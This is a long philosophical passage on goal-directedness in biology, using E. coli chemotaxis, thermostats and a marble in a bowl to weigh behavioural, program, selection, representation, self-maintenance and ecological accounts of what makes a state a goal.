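Nagel's main example was the water in the blood, which he took from Cannon. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, gives a simplified version, in which the kidneys take water out of the blood, the muscles release water into it, and the water content stays near 90 percent. (That figure is about right for plasma, the liquid part of blood, but too high for whole blood.)

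Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 3 kilograms of plasma contain 2.7 kilograms of water, and that a drink adds another 0.3 kilograms. If nothing else changed, the water content would rise to about 91 percent. But the kidneys may remove 0.2 kilograms more than usual while the muscles release 0.1 less, bringing the water content back to 90 percent. Other combinations, such as 0.25 and 0.05, would do the same.

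Nagel called a change like the drink a "primary variation", meaning a change in one variable that would take the system out of its goal state if all the others stayed the same. A system is "directively organized" toward a state if, for some range of primary variations, its other variables change in ways that keep it in that state or bring it back. The wider the range, the more directively organized the system is, so goal-directedness comes in degrees.

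This definition doesn't refer to minds or future causes. It also avoids the circularity of the 1943 account, which explained feedback by reference to a goal. An observer can pick any state and check whether the variables compensate for one another around it, without first deciding that the state is a goal.

### The marble in a bowl

Too many systems pass this test. A marble pushed up the side of a bowl in any direction rolls back and eventually settles at the bottom. Its behavior is plastic and persistent, but hardly anyone thinks the marble has a goal. Nagel admitted that the two conditions hold for "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored".

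Nagel rejected the idea that the marble has a goal to a very low degree, because a concept that applied to nearly everything would distinguish nothing. Bedau rejects the idea that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state it maintains. He argues that undiscovered organisms have goals that interest nobody, and that caring about a marble doesn't give it a goal.

Opinions about such cases have also changed with physics. Before Newton, people thought a falling stone was heading for its natural place. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, quotes a 1961 passage in which Nagel uses this history to argue that the distinction between systems with and without goals may not always have an objective basis.

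Nagel's solution was to require the variables to be independent. Within limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The marble seems to fail this requirement because, by the laws of physics, its distance from the bottom of the bowl determines the force pushing it back. For a marble of mass *m* at a small distance *x* from the bottom of a round bowl of radius *a*, that force is roughly *mgx*/*a*, where *g* is the strength of gravity.

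A Watt governor seems to pass the tests of persistence and plasticity. It has two weighted arms that swing outward as a steam engine speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, the arms can be in any position at any engine speed.

It is less clear exactly which variables have to be independent. Bedau tries six versions of the requirement and finds a problem with each.

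| Requirement | Problem |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables | Admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with temperature |
| At least two independent restoring forces | Admits a steel pendulum above a magnet |
| Independent restoring forces that are also coordinated | Excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the blood |
| Restoring forces independent of the disturbance | Excludes most real regulators, whose response has to match the disturbance |
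| The same, but ignoring any match that the system itself produces | Admits the marble |
| No simple and direct causal link from disturbance to response | Admits a pendulum with enough pointless complications |

In 1977, Nagel replied to criticism from the philosopher Andrew Woodfield by proposing to ignore matches that the system itself produces. The engine and governor match only because someone connected them, so they still count as independent. Bedau answers that the marble's return depends on the bowl in the same way, since the marble no longer rolls back if someone breaks the bowl. The independence requirement fails because the versions that exclude the marble either admit something very like it or also exclude real regulators.

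The source of energy separates these cases better. Whoever pushes the marble up the side supplies the energy that brings it back, and the same is true of the pendulum above the magnet. The kidneys run on energy from food, so their response to the same drink could be strong, weak or absent. This test is close to the requirement that Rosenblueth and Wiener relaxed in 1950. It isn't perfect, because a candle flame that recovers after a draft burns its own fuel and would probably pass.

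Bedau thinks that no condition on causes will work, because goal-directedness requires value and the marble's return to the bottom does nobody any good. He imagines an animal whose sense of balance depends on a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ. (Many invertebrates have something similar, a small stone that rests on sensitive hairs.) The object moves just as the marble did, but it is part of a goal-directed system.

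In this example, however, the marble seems to have gained a function rather than a goal. It helps the animal keep its balance, and balance is the animal's goal. The requirement that a goal be of value also fits badly with *E. coli* in MeAsp, where climbing the gradient brings the cell no food. Bedau allows a goal to lack value if a suitable person believed or intended that it would have value, but this exception does not help with a bacterium.

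### Goals that nobody can reach

In 1984 the philosopher Douglas Ehring argued that Nagel's definition also leaves out some real goals. The definition requires that a system be able to adjust its variables until they produce the goal, but no adjustment can produce an impossible goal. For centuries, for example, people tried one method after another to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a straightedge and compass. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that no method could work.

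The obvious way to handle failure is to consider what would happen in other circumstances. The salmon whose stream has dried up would reach it if it still flowed. No change in circumstances would have let the circle-squarers succeed, and their goal seems to depend on what they had in mind. Impossible goals are therefore a serious problem for Nagel's hope of covering people and bacteria with one definition. They matter less to an account limited to physiology, because it is hard to think of a physiological process directed at something impossible.

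Tugby argues that statements about what would happen have their own problems. Suppose a cat is waiting at a mousehole for a mouse, but its owner would offer it salmon as soon as one appeared. The cat would then ignore the mouse. The statement that the cat would catch the mouse unless something interfered is trivially true if "interfered" just means "stopped the cat from catching the mouse", and nobody could list every possible interference in advance.

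Ehring's example of a bird of prey that regularly wounds its targets without killing them raises a similar difficulty. Both what the bird does and what it would do suggest that its goal is to wound. A biologist could watch whether the bird keeps attacking wounded prey. If it does, its behavior does not end with wounding. If it always flies off, its behavior gives no reason to cite killing as the goal.

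### Measuring a bacterium and a person

An occasional distraction matters less to someone who measures a tendency over many trials. Lee and McShea put aside the search for a definition and measured persistence and plasticity in systems that most people already accept as goal-directed. Their formula for persistence is

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

*N* is the total number of moves, *G* is the number that go toward the goal, and *R* is the proportion that would do so by chance. *P* averages 0 for random movement and equals 1 when every move is toward the goal. Along a line without obstacles, *R* is 0.5, so *P* = 2*G*/*N* − 1.

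Plasticity is

*Q* = 1/*S*

where *S* is the slope of a graph of path length against starting distance. If starting 10 units farther away makes the path 20 units longer, *S* is 2 and *Q* is 0.5. A system that always takes the shortest path scores 1.

A person who almost always moves toward the goal, but in tiny zigzags, would have high persistence and low plasticity. A person who mostly shuffles about at random, but makes a few long dashes straight at the goal, would have low persistence and high plasticity.

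For the bacteria, Lee and McShea used another laboratory's recordings of *E. coli* in a channel with a steady MeAsp gradient. They ignored sideways movement and checked every half second whether each cell had moved up or down the gradient. They also divided the channel into 11 bands and calculated persistence separately for each. In most of them it was about 0.04, which means that

*G*/*N* = (1 + 0.04)/2 = 0.52

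About 52 percent of moves went up the gradient and 48 percent went down. The bias is small but unlikely to be chance, since it appeared in nine neighboring bands with roughly 25,000 moves in each. The values at the two ends of the channel were quite different, probably because the recordings cut off some of the cells' paths there.

To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea drew an arbitrary goal line across the channel and used only cells that reached it during the recording. One line gave a slope of 1.401 and a plasticity of 0.714. Another, at a higher concentration, gave 1.994 and 0.502. These scores may be too high because cells that wandered were less likely to reach the line in time to be included. Lee and McShea saw no reason to expect a systematic bias, but they gave no comparable figure for cells swimming without a gradient, some of which would also reach a nearby line quickly by chance.

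In the other experiment, a person moved one finger along a grid on a metal plate to find a heat source hidden underneath. The grid measured 17 by 9 units, and the person made 40 searches, each from the center. Chance moves toward the source were more likely in some places than others, so *R* varied. Between one and two units from the source, 89 of 136 moves (65.4 percent) went toward it, compared with an expected 37.9 percent by chance. Persistence there was therefore

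*P* = (0.654 − 0.379)/(1 − 0.379) = 0.44

At distances up to about 12 units, persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. It was generally higher within about 4 units, where the person could feel the warmth. Plasticity was only 0.176 because each extra unit of starting distance added more than five steps to the typical path. For much of that path, the person was searching metal that felt no warmer in any direction.

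These scores cannot be used to rank the person as more persistent than the bacterium, or the bacterium as more plastic than the person. Lee and McShea decline to rank them because the scores depend on the surroundings as well as the organism, and the two setups had little in common. They note that a human immersed in a MeAsp gradient would be at risk of drowning.

The result also depends on how a move is defined. Suppose a bacterium's half-second moves were all the same length and independent of each other, each with a 52 percent chance of going up. Over 101 moves, or about 50 seconds, the bacterium would then have about a 66 percent chance of ending higher than it began. Counting each stretch of 101 moves as a single move would raise persistence from 0.04 to about 0.3, well within the person's range.

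This weakens one of Lee and McShea's conclusions. They argue that persistence and plasticity are partly independent because the bacterium scored low on persistence and high on plasticity, while the person did the opposite. But they also say that the two setups are too different for their scores to be compared. The imaginary searchers, with their zigzags and dashes, are better evidence of partial independence. Lee and McShea's claim that goal-directedness comes in degrees is safer, because the scores also varied within each experiment.

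A researcher has to choose a goal and know where it is before counting the moves toward it, so neither measure can identify a goal. A marble sinking slowly through honey to the bottom of a bowl would score 1 for both persistence and plasticity. Lee and McShea accept this limit and set no score above which a system counts as goal-directed.

### Guidance from outside

McShea also has a theory of how systems become persistent and plastic. According to his "field theory", a larger structure, the field, surrounds a goal-directed entity and guides it. Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, give the examples of a torpedo in the sound field of a ship and a bacterium in a chemical gradient. Because the field is present wherever the entity strays, it can guide the entity back, and the entity can start from anywhere within the field.

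Fields can take many forms. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) describe a dung beetle that steers by the Milky Way as it rolls its ball straight away from the dung pile, where other beetles might steal it. In a fruit fly embryo, cells together produce molecular gradients that guide how each part of the body develops. For *E. coli*, the theory is right that a description of the cell's interior is not enough to explain where the cell ends up, because it leaves out the gradient.

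The main objection is that direction comes from inside, for example from genes or intentions. Babcock and McShea reply that the inner mechanism is necessary but does not provide the guidance. A torpedo's electronics contain no information about where the ship is, so that information must come from the sound.

This is true of the ship's location, but it does not explain why the torpedo approaches the ship rather than avoiding it. Rosenblueth and Wiener's light-seeking and light-avoiding machines would move in opposite directions in the same field. An entity's mechanism determines whether it moves toward the goal, even though the field helps determine where the goal is.

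Sometimes the guidance comes partly from inside the organism. Babcock and McShea point out that young sunflowers stop following the sun's path when grown under a fixed light. Outdoors, however, they turn back toward the east at night, before there is any sunlight to guide them.

Body temperature is harder still for the theory to explain, because nothing outside the body specifies 37 °C. McShea and Babcock allow fields within an organism, such as those in an embryo, so they could treat the body as a field that guides its own sweat glands and muscles. But the guidance would then come from inside the organism whose temperature is being regulated.

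### What behavior leaves open

Okasha concludes that attempts to define goal-directedness by a system's behavior have failed. He argues that no version can exclude the marble, pick out a single goal and allow for goals that a system never reaches. He adds that people often pursue a goal briefly and then give up, so persistence does not describe even all human purposes. In his view, the basic problem is that a process's actual behavior leaves its goal "heavily underdetermined".

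A single cell's track up a MeAsp gradient fits several goals, including reaching one end of the channel. Experiments can rule some of these out. If researchers reverse the gradient and the cells swim the other way, reaching that end was not their goal. Okasha grants that considering what a system would do in other circumstances may help, but he thinks it is better to stop relying on behavior alone and look inside the system.

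His argument is strong against a definition that uses only what a system actually does, but weaker against one that also uses experiments, which can show fairly well which state a system tends to reach. Still, experiments on behavior do not settle whether that state is a goal. Pushing a marble around a bowl in every possible way could confirm that it always returns to the bottom without giving any reason to call the bottom its goal.

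Okasha also distinguishes what makes a process goal-directed from how people can tell that it is. Behavior may be good evidence that a process is goal-directed even if something else makes it so. He thinks the most promising candidate for what makes it so is an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce the process. If goal-directed processes turn out to have no such feature in common, he would conclude that they are not a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature rather than one people impose. *E. coli* is a difficult case for the inner-state proposal because nothing in the cell seems to represent the peak of the gradient.

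## Programs, selection and self-maintenance as the source of a goal

Experiments on behavior cannot settle whether an end state is a goal, so biologists and philosophers have also proposed that what makes it one is a program inside the organism, a history of natural selection, an inner representation, or the work an organism does to stay alive. Whether a swimming *E. coli* or a room thermostat has a goal depends on which proposal one accepts.

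### Teleonomy

Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" in a 1958 chapter on adaptation. He argued there that biologists could now describe ends without embarrassment, partly because engineers had built machines that seek them. He later told Mayr that the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had strongly influenced him. The psychologist Floyd Allport had used "teleonomy" in 1937 for describing people's behavior by what they seem to be trying to do, but there is no evidence that Pittendrigh knew this.

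As Nahas explains, Pittendrigh meant the word to be purely descriptive. A biologist can see that a feature helps an animal get food or escape without knowing the feature's history or treating the end as a cause. The origin of such organization still needs explaining, and Pittendrigh explained it by natural selection.

Pittendrigh also held that all organization is organization for some end, including that of an army or a room. On that view, *E. coli*, a thermostat and a well-arranged bookshelf all have ends. Nahas objects that Pittendrigh never explained what about organization directs it to an end. Pittendrigh's term made talk of ends more respectable but gave biologists no way to tell which systems have them.

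### Mayr's program

Mayr used "teleonomic" more narrowly. In 1974 he applied it to any process or behavior that "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". In his 1992 version, which Okasha sets out, a teleonomic process has an endpoint at which it stops, and an evolved program encodes that endpoint. One of his examples was a bacterium moving to an area with more oxygen. The program exists before the process starts, so no future event has to cause it. The programs Mayr had in mind were mainly instructions in DNA, but he also allowed for "open" programs that learning can modify.

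He distinguished these processes from "teleomatic" ones, such as a rock falling or hot iron cooling, which reach an end by following physical laws. The marble in the bowl would also be teleomatic. He put planned action in a third category. In a recorded interview, Mayr gave the example of a pride of lions that splits in two to surround its prey. He also said that "cosmic teleology", a built-in drive toward perfection, does not exist.

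Mayr thought that feedback helps a system reach its goal precisely but does not determine the goal. A person sets a thermostat, and a naval officer chooses a torpedo's target. Mayr believed that in an organism the genetic program determines the goal.

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, suggest that Mayr was also trying to avoid a problem with determinism. Seeking a goal seems to require the possibility of failure, as when squirrels eat most of an oak's acorns, but in a deterministic world the fate of each acorn is already fixed. They argue that Mayr did not need to avoid this problem, because freedom is always freedom from something in particular. The helium atoms in a drifting balloon may obey physical laws exactly and still be free to move anywhere inside it. If they are right, goals do not need a special kind of cause for failure to be possible.

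Nagel raised several objections to the program view in 1977. He found the idea of an open program obscure. He pointed out that the knee-jerk reflex is programmed but does not seem goal-directed, and that excluding automatic processes would also exclude clocks, which Mayr wanted to include. His main objection was that people cannot observe the program, so they must judge whether a process is goal-directed in some other way. Okasha answers this with his distinction between what makes a process goal-directed and how people can tell that it is. People could recognize gold long before anyone knew what made it gold.

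Mayr's endpoint requirement fits neither of our systems. A cell near the peak of a gradient keeps running and tumbling, and a thermostat keeps switching the heating on and off after the room is warm.

The idea of a genetic program has a more serious problem. Okasha considers it at best a metaphor, because genes respond to conditions in the cell and its surroundings as much as they control them. In *E. coli*, the motors respond to a change in attractant far too quickly for the cell to read a gene and make a new protein first. The genes specify CheA, CheY and the other proteins, and the interactions of those proteins control the swimming. Calling the whole arrangement a program would just rename the mechanism, no part of which encodes a destination.

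Nahas adds that if the program determines the goal, a mutation in the program seems to give the organism a new goal. A cell that lost CheY would then have the goal of never tumbling, and biologists would have no grounds for calling it defective. To call it defective, they need a standard from outside the cell's present program.

### Selection as the source of the end

Natural selection can provide that standard. The evolutionary biologist George Williams, in *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, treats it as the only acceptable theory of how adaptations arise. He writes that selection favors a gene only for its average effectiveness in producing individuals that pass on as many copies of it as possible. This criterion alone would give every trait the same end. Climbing gradients has the more specific end of getting food because that is probably how it helped the ancestors of *E. coli* to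 reproduce. By this standard, a cell without CheY is defective. A thermostat has no such ancestors, so its end would have to come from its designer or user.

Mayr kept selection out of his definition, calling the origin of a program "an entirely independent matter" from how the program works now. He also worried that calling adapted structures goal-directed would make evolution itself seem to have a goal, when selection only favors what has already succeeded. Nahas goes further, arguing that a watch is for telling the time because its maker intended it for that, while natural selection has no intentions. In his view, a purpose that comes from selection is therefore only a metaphor, as when Pittendrigh wrote in 1993 that "Darwin's Demon was the programmer".

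This criticism applies to accounts that treat selection as a kind of designer. But a biologist can claim, without mentioning a designer, that gradient climbing spread because it brought cells food. This is an ordinary causal claim that could turn out to be false.

Selection identifies the function of climbing but not the goal of a particular swim, which differs from that function in a gradient of MeAsp. A new way of climbing also has to exist before selection can favor it. In the evolution experiment with cells that lacked CheR, the first cell to regain some ability to climb presumably had no ancestors that had climbed without CheR. If that cell's swimming was directed up the gradient, past selection for that way of climbing cannot explain why.

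### An inner state that represents the goal

Okasha proposes that a goal-directed process is produced partly by an inner state that represents the goal. This keeps something of Mayr's view without the program. The representation need not be conscious. A system could compare it with the actual state and act to reduce the difference. The proposal would explain why deliberate human action counts as goal-directed and how people can pursue impossible goals, such as squaring the circle.

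A room thermostat fits this proposal well, since it compares the temperature on its dial with the actual one.

*E. coli* also makes a comparison, but it compares the current concentration with the concentration a few seconds ago, which methylation reflects. Neither concentration represents the peak or food, and the pathway responds to MeAsp, which is useless to the cell, just as it does to aspartate.

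Attractant lowers CheA's activity and so makes tumbling less likely. A defender of the proposal could argue that the pathway as a whole therefore represents the goal, but the cell does not compare this arrangement with anything. If being built to end up somewhere were enough to represent that place, a bowl's shape would represent the marble's resting place, and the requirement would exclude almost nothing.

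Taken strictly, then, Okasha's proposal implies that the thermostat has a goal and the bacterium does not. Okasha doubts that the proposal covers every case. He notes that only some goal-directed animal behavior works by comparison with a represented goal, and that a tadpole's development would qualify only if something in the tadpole's genes represented the adult frog.

An alternative is to treat representation as one way of reaching a goal rather than as what makes something a goal. Okasha describes a detour by *Portia* spiders that supports this. The spiders go around obstacles to reach prey they can no longer see, as if they had planned a route. Experiments indicate that they choose each direction by a simple rule about the horizontal lines they see. The discovery ruled out a plan, but the spiders still reach their prey by a detour.

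### Intrinsic and derived purpose

Many people would find it odd for a thermostat to have a better claim to a goal than a living cell. The thermostat's purpose seems to be derived from the people who want a warm room, just as an axe is for chopping wood because people want wood chopped. An organism's purpose seems to be intrinsic. This contrast goes back to ancient Greece. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato thought that living things are directed toward a good outside themselves, while Aristotle placed the source of their development within them.

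The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas used this distinction in a 1953 critique of cybernetics and developed the argument in a 1966 book. In his example, a pilot steers a ship by its instruments, and the purpose belongs to the pilot rather than to the pilot and ship combined. Jonas argued that if a self-correcting device replaces the pilot, cyberneticists have to locate the purpose in the whole assembly of sensors, motors and connections.

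But keeping to a course was only a means to something the pilot wanted. If the pilot was merely following orders, he was acting like a machine, and the purpose was his commander's. The commander's purpose then needs explaining. Jonas thought this regress could stop only at the goals people live by, and he traced those to something all organisms share. A rock goes on existing if nothing disturbs it, but an organism has to keep taking in matter and energy and replacing its own parts. Jonas wrote in 1968 that "'To be' is the organism's intrinsic goal".

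Jonas thought that cybernetics could not explain failure either. For him, when a patient with purpose tremor spills his water, the spill counts as a failure because the patient is trying to quench his thirst and the outcome matters to him. The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon added that for an organism, stability is a means, not an end. An organism sometimes survives by changing its internal structure, whereas a simple regulator keeps restoring the same state.

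Nahas draws on these critics to argue that cybernetics and both versions of teleonomy made the same mistake of modeling organisms on artifacts and leaving out the agent to which a goal must belong. He argues that artifacts cannot be the starting point for explaining agents, because artifacts get their purposes only from agents. Jonas thought that we recognize purpose in other organisms only because we are alive ourselves. Nahas finds this idea hard to reconcile with science, so he looks for other ways to define an agent.

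### Goals from self-maintenance

The philosopher Matteo Mossio and colleagues try to define intrinsic purpose by how an organism is organized. They begin with constraints, which channel a process without being changed by it while it takes place. The cylinder of a car engine, for example, directs the force of burning fuel against the piston. A set of constraints has "closure" if each constraint depends on at least one other in the set and at least one other depends on that constraint.

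In *E. coli*, the membrane keeps the cell's enzymes together, and some of those enzymes make the materials for the membrane. The cell has closure even though it takes in energy and matter from outside. An engine has constraints but no closure, because running the engine does not rebuild the cylinder. A thermostat also lacks closure, and it can stay on the wall for years after it stops working, while a cell that stops maintaining itself falls apart.

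Mossio and his colleague Leonardo Bich argue that a system with closure has a purpose because what it does helps explain why it still exists. Its goal is to go on existing, and its parts have functions because they contribute to that. They don't think a cycle alone is enough, and they exclude the weather cycle because its activity does not help create the conditions that make it possible.

The account gives a clear reason to treat a bacterium differently from a thermostat, but it provides only one kind of goal, self-maintenance. Salmon swim upriver to spawn and die from the effort, and people smoke although it shortens their lives. Finding food helps a cell survive, but climbing a MeAsp gradient does not. The account therefore explains what the pathway is for, but not where a particular cell is heading.

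The philosopher Luca Corti also objects that closure does not produce a standard of success. A cell may have to keep its membrane intact to survive, but it doesn't follow that the cell *ought* to survive.

Self-maintenance may still explain why reaching food matters to a bacterium in a way that a warm room does not matter to a thermostat. It does not explain how the bacterium reaches food or how the thermostat keeps the room warm. Self-maintenance and the ability to steer toward an end can each occur without the other. A mutant bacterium without CheY can maintain itself and divide in well-stirred broth, where food is everywhere, but it can't climb a gradient. A sound-guided torpedo corrects its course toward a ship but does not maintain itself.

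The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had seen part of this problem in 1972. They described living things as networks that continually produce their own components, much as Mossio and colleagues later did. But they concluded that purpose had no explanatory value, because the network's operation could be explained without it. Varela changed his mind after reading Jonas. Nahas points out that Varela changed his philosophical assumptions while keeping the same description of the network.

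### Goals from the organism's way of acting

The philosophers Denis Walsh and Fermín Fulda base their ecological account on what organisms do rather than how they maintain themselves. An organism has a repertoire of things it can do, and its surroundings offer it opportunities, or "affordances". They count an organism as an agent if it can bias its repertoire in response to those opportunities to attain its goals. They define a goal as a state that the organism can reliably reach in a range of circumstances.

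*E. coli* fits this description closely. Its repertoire consists of runs and tumbles, a gradient gives it a way to reach more attractant, and the cell biases its repertoire by making its runs up the gradient longer. When the chemical is harmful, the runs down the gradient are longer instead. Walsh holds that a teleological explanation describes this dependence of means on goals. The means would differ if the goal were different, and the explanation shows how the behavior helps to reach the goal.

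It is less clear why a thermostat would not qualify. It has a small repertoire, switching the heating on or off, which it biases according to the room's temperature. Walsh and Fulda mean their account to apply to organisms, but Nahas acknowledges that it may not specify well enough which systems it covers. He suggests that an agent pursues a whole way of life, in which many goal-directed activities fit together over its life cycle. A bacterium feeds, grows and divides as well as swimming, while a thermostat only controls the heating.

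Walsh and Fulda also take goals as given, whereas Mossio and colleagues try to derive them from something more basic. Fulda defends this by comparing goals to viscosity, which physicists can measure and use in explanations without describing each molecule of a fluid. The comparison supports using the concept of a goal before anyone knows the mechanism, but goals, unlike viscosity, have no agreed measure.

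### What a closer look could reveal

Learning more about a mechanism can settle whether a system contains a representation of its goal. A thermostat's dial setting represents its target temperature. Decades of work on chemotaxis have found nothing in *E. coli* that represents the peak concentration of an attractant, and have made it less plausible that a genetic program directs each swim.

Researchers can discover a self-maintaining organization in the same way, but only if they look beyond the part that produces the behavior. The cell makes the chemotaxis proteins with other machinery, which depends in turn on the nutrients that swimming can bring. Someone could therefore understand every step from receptor to motor without learning that the cell maintains itself.

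The ecological account depends less on such discoveries. Berg and Brown used their tracking microscope to establish that *E. coli* biases its runs toward attractant, without knowing that CheY existed.

A cell's present mechanism does not determine its selection history. Suppose a laboratory deleted the CheR gene from an ordinary cell and then gave it all the mutations of the evolved strain that lacks CheR. The copy and the original would have the same parts and climb chemical gradients in the same way, but only the original would descend from cells that competed to spread through agar with those mutations. Biologists can often find evidence of selection by comparing the genes of many strains, but they could not tell which of these two cells had evolved by examining only the two cells.

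## Whether a known mechanism makes the goal redundant

A cell's ancestry may help to explain why it has chemotaxis proteins, but the cell's present parts and surroundings are enough to explain how it swims today. Someone who knows the mechanism can use this to argue that the goal of a swim is redundant:

1. The mechanism is enough to produce every movement the cell makes.
2. If an explanation adds no predictions to those we already have, we can drop it.
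3. Once we know the mechanism, the goal adds no predictions, so we can drop the goal.

### Testing the premises

Taken literally, the claim that the mechanism is enough is false of *E. coli*, because where a cell goes also depends on the gradient, collisions with water molecules and chance switches of its motors. But knowing that the cell's goal is more MeAsp doesn't tell a biologist when it will next tumble or which way it will then face. The claim needs only a small correction, which is that the mechanism and the surroundings together determine how likely each movement is.

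The rule about dropping explanations is too broad, because it would also eliminate the mechanism that is supposed to make the goal redundant. A physicist who could follow every atom in the cell and the water could predict the cell's movements without the concept of a protein, so by the same rule biologists should drop CheA and CheY along with the goal.

Biologists can delete a protein such as CheY and see what changes, but they can't delete the goal and leave everything else as it was. A critic of goals could raise this as an objection, and it does show that the goal is not an extra part of the cell. But drift speed isn't a part of the cell either, and biologists still measure it and try to explain it.

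The rule also concerns what people need to say rather than what is true. Someone who knows that a box holds twelve eggs learns nothing from being told that the number is even, but the statement is still true.

The goal plausibly adds no predictions about a single cell whose mechanism is known, but this is less obvious for cells with different mechanisms.

### Charles Taylor on what a goal requires

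In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), Charles Taylor held that a behavior is directed at a goal if it occurs because it is needed to reach that goal in the situation. For example, a cat may climb because that is the only way to reach a bird. An observer can test this explanation by checking whether the cat stops climbing when the bird flies down to the lawn.

A teleological law singles out one result, which comes about unless something interferes. Turner, in *Cause, the Persistence of Teleology, and the Origins of the Philosophy*, quotes Charles Taylor's contrast between such laws and Newton's principle of inertia, which singles out no direction in which bodies naturally move.

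Charles Taylor thought that more basic laws explain less basic ones, and that truly purposive behavior needs a teleological law at the most basic level. *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds* discusses his example of a mechanical dog that engineers have programmed to chase rabbits. Because non-teleological laws can explain the dog's movements, he concluded that its behavior is not really purposive. He thought the same would be true of people if such laws explained their behavior, but that the evidence available in 1964 could not settle whether they did.

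By this standard, *E. coli* has no goal. Suppose a ring of water with very little serine surrounds a patch that is rich in it. A cell outside the ring has to cross the ring to reach the patch, but it tumbles sooner when it heads toward the ring. The cell responds to the recent change in concentration, whether or not the goal requires that response.

In *Cognitive ethology* (1983), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett builds on Charles Taylor's account and tries to deal with such cases. He points out that no animal does everything its goal requires. Someone could decide to feed an animal only if it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession, and the animal would go hungry because it had no way of knowing this. Bennett therefore asks only that the animal act on the information it has about what will bring it the goal.

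With this repair, the law fits *E. coli* better. The cell's only information is whether the attractant concentration has recently risen or fallen, and it acts on that. But "the cell does what its information indicates will bring more attractant" now covers the same cases as "the cell tumbles less after a rise and more after a fall", so the goal law is true but adds nothing to the description of the mechanism.

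The physiologist Denis Noble raised a different objection in 1967, that Charles Taylor's view required cases where behavior differed without any matching difference in the body. Noble (2022) recalls in *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour* that Taylor replied that it required no such cases. Even if every behavior had its own neural state, an explanatory pattern might appear only in the behaviors. Noble answered that the dispute would then be conceptual rather than empirical.

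That seems only partly right, because researchers can look for a pattern in the inner states, and in *E. coli* they have found one. A drop in CheY-P makes runs longer, whichever attractant caused the drop.

### Malcolm's man on the ladder

The philosopher Norman Malcolm argued in *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968) that a complete mechanistic explanation of human movements would rule out explaining them by purposes. He imagined a theory of the nervous system that could explain and predict every movement except those caused by outside forces. In his example, the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof, and the man climbs a ladder to get it back. Malcolm reasoned that if the state of the man's nerves was enough to cause each movement, he would have climbed the same way without wanting his hat, so his wanting it would not explain why he climbed.

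Malcolm did not think that neural laws could be more basic than the principle behind purposive explanations. According to that principle, a person who wants something and believes an act is necessary for it will perform the act if nothing stands in the way. Malcolm considered this true because of what "want" means. If a man's hat is on the roof and he has a ladder, no fear of heights and no other reason to stay on the ground, but he still doesn't climb up, then he doesn't want the hat.

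No experiment could refute the principle, but Malcolm thought a complete neural theory would leave it with nothing to apply to, because nobody would have any wants or intentions. He added that nobody could then assert the theory, since asserting something is an intentional act.

The weak step is from "the neural state was enough" to "he would have climbed even without wanting his hat". The motion of the molecules in a kettle of boiling water is enough to scald a hand, but the water would not have scalded the hand if it had been cold, because the molecules in cold water move differently. *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds* similarly replies that if the man had not wanted his hat, some of the events in his nervous system would not have happened, and he would have stayed on the ground.

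Malcolm rejected the idea that an intention *is* a neural state, partly because he thought it meaningless to ask where in the brain an intention is. But the reply works even if he was right about that, as long as the man's nerves would have been in a different state if he had not wanted his hat. In a postscript, Malcolm admitted that he had not really proved the two kinds of explanation incompatible.

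One cause does sometimes displace another. In another of Malcolm's examples, a man turns a doorknob and the door opens, but a hidden electric device unconnected to the knob has opened it. Turning the knob does not explain why the door opened, because the device would have opened it anyway.

Unlike the turn of the knob, a bacterium's goal of reaching more attractant can't be removed without changing the mechanism, for example by making attractants raise CheA's activity in *E. coli* instead of lowering it. The altered cell would tumble more when moving up the gradient and drift down it. It is therefore false that the cell would have climbed without the goal.

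Malcolm also imagined a technician who could predict every movement of a boy chasing a ball from the boy's nervous system, without considering where the ball was. This weakens the case for explaining his behavior by a purpose less than it seems to, because light from the ball affects the boy's nerves, which would have been in a different state if the ball had rolled the other way. Similarly, a biologist could correctly predict how often a motor will switch from the amount of CheY-P, without knowing about the gradient, but that prediction would not explain why the amount of CheY-P changes as the cell swims.

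### Bennett's condition

Malcolm's argument fails to show that a mechanism makes a goal-directed explanation false, but the explanation could still be unnecessary. Under Bennett's proposed test, goal language is justified only if it unites a class of behavior that no single mechanistic generalization covers.

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett uses a thermostat as an example of where goal-directed explanation fails. An observer could say that the thermostat does what it can to keep a room close to 68 °F. But its switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70. Bennett thought that this rule covers everything the thermostat does, and that we should prefer it because it uses more basic and widely applicable concepts.

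*Cognitive ethology* uses the example of an animal that seems to avoid leopards to show when a mechanism makes a goal redundant. Suppose the animal always detects leopards by the same smell and always responds with the same movement. "This smell produces this movement" then covers every case, so the explanation doesn't need to mention leopards. But suppose the animal also responds to other signs of leopards, and climbs, hides or runs depending on what will get it away. These signs and movements have nothing in common except their connection with leopards, so only a generalization about avoiding leopards covers them all. An observer can distinguish the two cases by seeing what the animal does when there are signs of a leopard but not the usual smell.

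Donald Davidson, another philosopher, took Bennett to mean that an animal could lose its goals when scientists discovered its mechanism. Bennett replied that what matters is whether a single mechanism exists, not whether anyone knows about it. On his view, then, research can only reveal that a goal was already redundant.

Christopher Peacocke objected that the condition would deny goals to a creature with only one way of catching flies. Bennett accepted this result if the creature made one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus. If it made the same movement in response to many kinds of stimulus, he thought it would meet the condition.

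Variety alone still does not support predictions about new cases. Bennett imagines a man, Joe, who hates about forty cities for forty unrelated reasons. By coincidence, they are exactly the cities he knows with a ward system. This gives no reason to expect that Joe will hate the next such city. Similarly, an animal's many methods of getting food support predictions about new methods only if something explains why it has them all, such as selection for getting food or the animal's ability to learn.

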